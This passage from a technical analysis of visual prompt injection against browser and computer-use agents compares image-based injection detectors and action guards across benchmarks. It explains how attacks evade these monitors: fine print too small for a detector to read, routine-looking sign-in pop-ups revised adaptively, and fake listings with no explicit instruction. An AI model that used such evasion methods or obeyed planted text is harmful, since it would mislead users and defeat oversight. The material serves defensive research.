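| Image embeddings (CLIP ViT-B/32) | 224 × 224 | 1.2 pixels | 6 pixels |
| LLaVA-1.5, prompted or fine-tuned | 336 × 336 | 1 to 2 pixels | 5 to 9 pixels |
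| DE-FIVE's embeddings (LLaVA-1.6) | up to 672 pixels wide for a wide screen | 2 pixels | 10 pixels |
| GPT-4o, prompted | about 1365 × 768 | 4.3 pixels | 20 pixels |
| SnapGuard and WARD, given a native capture | 3840 × 2160 | 12 pixels | 21 pixels |
| SnapGuard and WARD, given the shrunken screenshot | 1429 × 804 | 4.5 pixels | 21 pixels |

If DeAction and Anthropic's classifiers use the images the application sends to the model and don't shrink them further, the letters in their input would be the same heights as in the last row.

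These heights are calculated, and the tests described below don't vary the size of the injected text, so we can only infer that a detector would miss small print. That inference is safe for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, because a letter one or two pixels high has no recognisable shape. CLIP's usual preprocessing also keeps only a square from the middle of the image. This removes 44% of a widescreen screenshot, including any text near the left or right edge.

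An application that shrinks a screenshot for the agent has both the native and the shrunken version, so the result for WARD and SnapGuard depends on which one the developer gives them. Even with the native version, a detector may not be able to read the text. If WARD's visual tokens cover 32 × 32 pixels, as in Qwen3-VL, a 12-pixel letter spans only 0.38 tokens per side, and WARD is far smaller than the models that read text of that size well.

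SnapGuard doesn't seem to depend much on fine detail. When Du and colleagues added random noise to the images, its overall score stayed at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderate noise raised it slightly. They explain that SnapGuard mainly picks up broad texture and structure. Such a detector can tolerate a poor image but has little chance of noticing one extra line in the fine print. Du and colleagues mention rescaled screenshots as a reason for the test, but they added only noise.

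### The first benchmark

*WAInjectBench*, which first appeared in October 2025, compared 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. Six worked on text and six on images, and each group included one combination of detectors. The image set contained 2,022 malicious images from six kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones.

| Image detector | Malicious images caught | False alarm rate on screenshots |
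|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 38.1% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 20.8% | 12.1% |
| JailGuard | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Image embeddings | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, prompted | 0% | 0% |
| Any of the five | 49.8% | 16.8% |

GPT-4o detected between 75% and 94% of the attacks that visibly changed a page with pop-ups, posts, messages or form fields, but none of the screenshots altered with adversarial noise and 3% of the product images altered that way.

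Low resolution can explain at most part of LLaVA's failure. The prompted version caught none of the pop-up attacks, while the fine-tuned version caught 58% at the same image size. Some of that gain probably came from flagging more screenshots of every kind, given the 12% false alarm rate.

One of the attacks, EIA, normally makes its injected form field nearly transparent. GPT-4o caught 78% of the EIA screenshots, but this is little evidence of how well it detects text that people can't see, because Liu and colleagues count these screenshots among the visibly altered ones and don't report results by contrast.

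Training an embedding detector on one web attack sometimes helped it catch others, but the version trained on the product-image attack also flagged 20% of harmless screenshots.

PromptArmor's performance on the benchmark also depended on wording. The detector, which asks GPT-4o to judge text, caught 70% of one set of planted posts, but only 36% after the researchers rewrote them by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping the attacker's aim.

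Later detectors did much better. SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of attacks drawn from the same benchmark, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. It took 1.8 seconds per image instead of GPT-4o's 14.5, but it also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. WARD caught every attack in four outside test sets, including VPI-Bench, and raised false alarms on about 0.25% of steps when agents worked on ordinary websites.

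WARD also resisted most adaptive attacks. When an attacker model had ten attempts per page, 3% to 6% of pages got past it, compared with 22% to 29% before the final stage of training. In one failure that Cao and colleagues show, the user wanted a list of second-hand bikes, and the attacker added a box of invented listings in exactly the requested format. The box contained no instruction, and WARD passed it as a normal part of the site.

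### Harmless-looking pop-ups

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this weakness. AdaptiveVPI, which appeared in November 2026, has 360 pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up that looks routine, such as a request to sign in again or to prove that the user is human. Its button leads to the attacker's site or starts a malicious download, but the screenshot doesn't show the address.

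An attack counted as a compromise if the agent requested the file, typed into the fake sign-in form or granted the permission before the defence intervened. Half the pages were for browser agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of page elements, and half were for computer agents, which receive only a screenshot. Both kinds of agent used Qwen3-VL-8B.

The researchers tested the defence first against fixed pop-ups and then against an adaptive attacker who knew how it worked, but not its internal weights. The attacker had up to ten rounds to revise the wording and background in response to the defence's feedback. The compromise rates follow.

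| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer agent, fixed | Computer agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Image embeddings | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, prompted | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

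Averaged across all the defences tested, adaptive attacks compromised browser agents 91.99% of the time and computer agents 91.87% of the time. Against some defences, they succeeded more often than attacks on undefended agents, because the revised pop-ups were also better at persuading the agent.

SnapGuard did well against the fixed pop-ups partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from the image statistic, not the text, and the plain borders in the browser screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold. Most of that protection disappeared once the attacker could adjust the page in response to SnapGuard's measurements.

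WARD's result is more informative because it stopped every compromise when the same researchers used VPI-Bench pop-ups, which openly state the malicious task. WARD could evidently detect an instruction that did not fit the user's task, but it had little evidence of an attack when the pop-up looked like one a real site would display.

The researchers then trained WARD on their own attack pages. This cut the compromise rate to 0% for both kinds of agent, but the detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. On pages with the same layout as the attacks but an honest notice, its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer agents and to 76.7% for browser agents. On harmless versions of the VPI-Bench pop-ups, it rose from 0% to more than 42% for both.

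All the AdaptiveVPI pop-ups were legible, with a title, a short message and a button in the middle of the page. The benchmark therefore tests whether a detector can judge what text means, and its 92% can't be used as an estimate for fine print. A detector given sharper images would probably have done no better.

The two weaknesses are still connected. An attacker can write a blunt command if the text is too small for the detector to read, but must also make the command look innocent if the detector receives it at a readable size. That is harder to do with a sentence that must change an amount on an expense form than with a button marked "Continue".

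### False alarms over a whole task

A detector checks many images in one task. If it flags a share f of harmless images, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n images is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

An agent that takes 20 screenshots and zooms in 10 times produces 30 images. If a detector has a 1% false alarm rate per image, and false alarms are independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, of harmless tasks of this length. To keep that figure below 5%, the false alarm rate per image would have to be under 0.17%.

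| Detector | Measured false alarm rate | Chance of a false alarm in 30 images |
|---|---|---|
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 0.25% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.28% | 8% |
| SnapGuard | 14% | 99% |

The last column assumes that false alarms on different images are independent, which is too pessimistic for a real task. Successive screenshots often show nearly the same page, so a detector that passes the first will usually pass the next. If all 30 images were identical, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, not 26%. Crops of different regions vary more, so zooming moves the figure towards 26%. In a similar calculation for text, Liu and colleagues estimate that a combined detector that wrongly flags 2.48% of comments would wrongly flag about 15.5% of pages, because a page has nearly seven comments on average.

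How much a false alarm disrupts a task depends on what the alarm triggers. In AdaptiveVPI, an alarm ends the task. Under Anthropic's current design, it only makes Claude check where an instruction came from, so the user may not notice a false alarm. But a correct alarm stops the attack only if Claude then reaches the right conclusion.

### Why new text in a crop is not a warning sign

ScaleGuard flags text that appears only in shrunken copies of an image, which works because very few harmless images contain such text. A detector could similarly compare a crop with the whole view and flag text that appears only in the crop, but it would also flag the many harmless images with words that appear only when a model zooms in.

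Bayes' rule gives the value of such a clue. If N means that the crop contains new text, then

odds of an attack given N = odds of an attack before × P(N | attack) / P(N | no attack).

A clue is useful only if the last fraction is well above 1. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence on the receipt in the same small print as the refund policy. The planted sentence, the refund policy and the tax number all become readable in the crop. P(N) is close to 1 with or without an attack, so the odds hardly change. Agents zoom in mainly to find text they couldn't read before, so a rule against new text would be triggered whenever a zoom succeeded. For example, all the text questions in ZoomGain are about text that was unreadable before zooming, and none of that text was an attack.

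Comparing the text in a crop with the text found by earlier scans can help a detector decide what to check. It should check any text that appears only in the crop, because no earlier scan could have read it. It then has to judge that text by its content, for instance whether it is addressed to an AI system or contains a request outside the user's task.

### Where to put the check

Developers have at least four ways to stop unscanned text from reaching the agent or to limit the damage it can do. The researchers above didn't test any of them against small text with a zoom tool switched on, so comparing them relies mostly on inference.

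Scanning every crop is the most direct remedy, because the detector receives the same enlarged letters as the agent, at the same time. In the worked example, even the weakest detectors would get letters 5 or 6 pixels high instead of a single dot. This adds only one check per zoom, and WARD takes about two seconds per check and can run while the agent is reasoning.

Researchers trained and tuned these detectors on images other than crops. A crop has no surrounding page, and it may contain half a sentence whose other half is in the next crop. SnapGuard's image statistic, φ, would have a more basic problem, because enlarging an image lowers it. Enlarging an image k times spreads each edge over k times as many pixels, which divides g by k and φ by about k². A harmless page that scored 17,000 would score about 5,300 after the enlargement of 1.79 in the worked example. After an enlargement of 2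 it would score 4,250, which is below the alarm threshold. A crop of a receipt is mostly blank paper and would score lower even before enlargement. Developers would have to set a new threshold for crops or rely on the extracted text alone.

Scanning the native image in tiles before the agent starts would find small text anywhere in it, including places the agent never enlarges. This suits an uploaded photograph, which doesn't change during the task. The tiles should overlap so that the scan doesn't miss sentences that cross a boundary. Covering a 4K screen takes about 25 tiles, and so about 25 times as many tokens as the usual screenshot. More tiles also produce more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per tile, one screen has a 22% chance of raising at least one, and 20 different screens have a 99% chance. On a live display, the scan can be out of date by the time the agent zooms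 in.

The third option is to let the agent crop only from the copy that the detector has already scanned. The agent then receives no unscanned pixels, even if the screen changes between the scan and the zoom. But if that copy is a shrunken screenshot, zooming loses most of its value. All eight models in the symbol tests did worse with crops from a shrunken copy.

A detector and an agent may not be able to read the same text even when they use the same pixels. GPT-5.6 found more symbols in an image when researchers doubled its size without adding detail. Similarly, an agent could enlarge a crop and read letters that were too small for a weaker detector to read in the full image. A better design would store one capture at native resolution, scan it in tiles and make every crop from it, but the developer would have to pay to scan each tile.

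A guard that checks actions can work even if nobody finds the injected text, because it judges what the agent is about to do. In AdaptiveVPI, DeAction stopped some fixed attacks that WARD missed, especially those that led to clicks on notifications and browser extensions unrelated to the task. It did worse against adaptive attacks, and it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the computer agent. Zhang and colleagues ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B instead of its original model, so a stronger guard might do better. Anthropic uses both approaches in Cowork. When users let Claude approve its own actions, it reviews each one before running it, and permanently deleting files always requires the user's permission.

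Scanning every crop is probably the best first step for an agent that zooms only occasionally, because it gives the detector the same resolution as the agent and adds only modest computation. It would not catch an instruction that sounds innocent, so actions that matter still need a separate check. In the receipt example, a guard that checks only the type of action would allow a wrong amount, because entering an amount is the agent's task. The guard would have to compare the number on the form with the total on the receipt. A separate program could do this by reading the total from its own crop of the native image, without passing the fine print to the agent that fills in the form.
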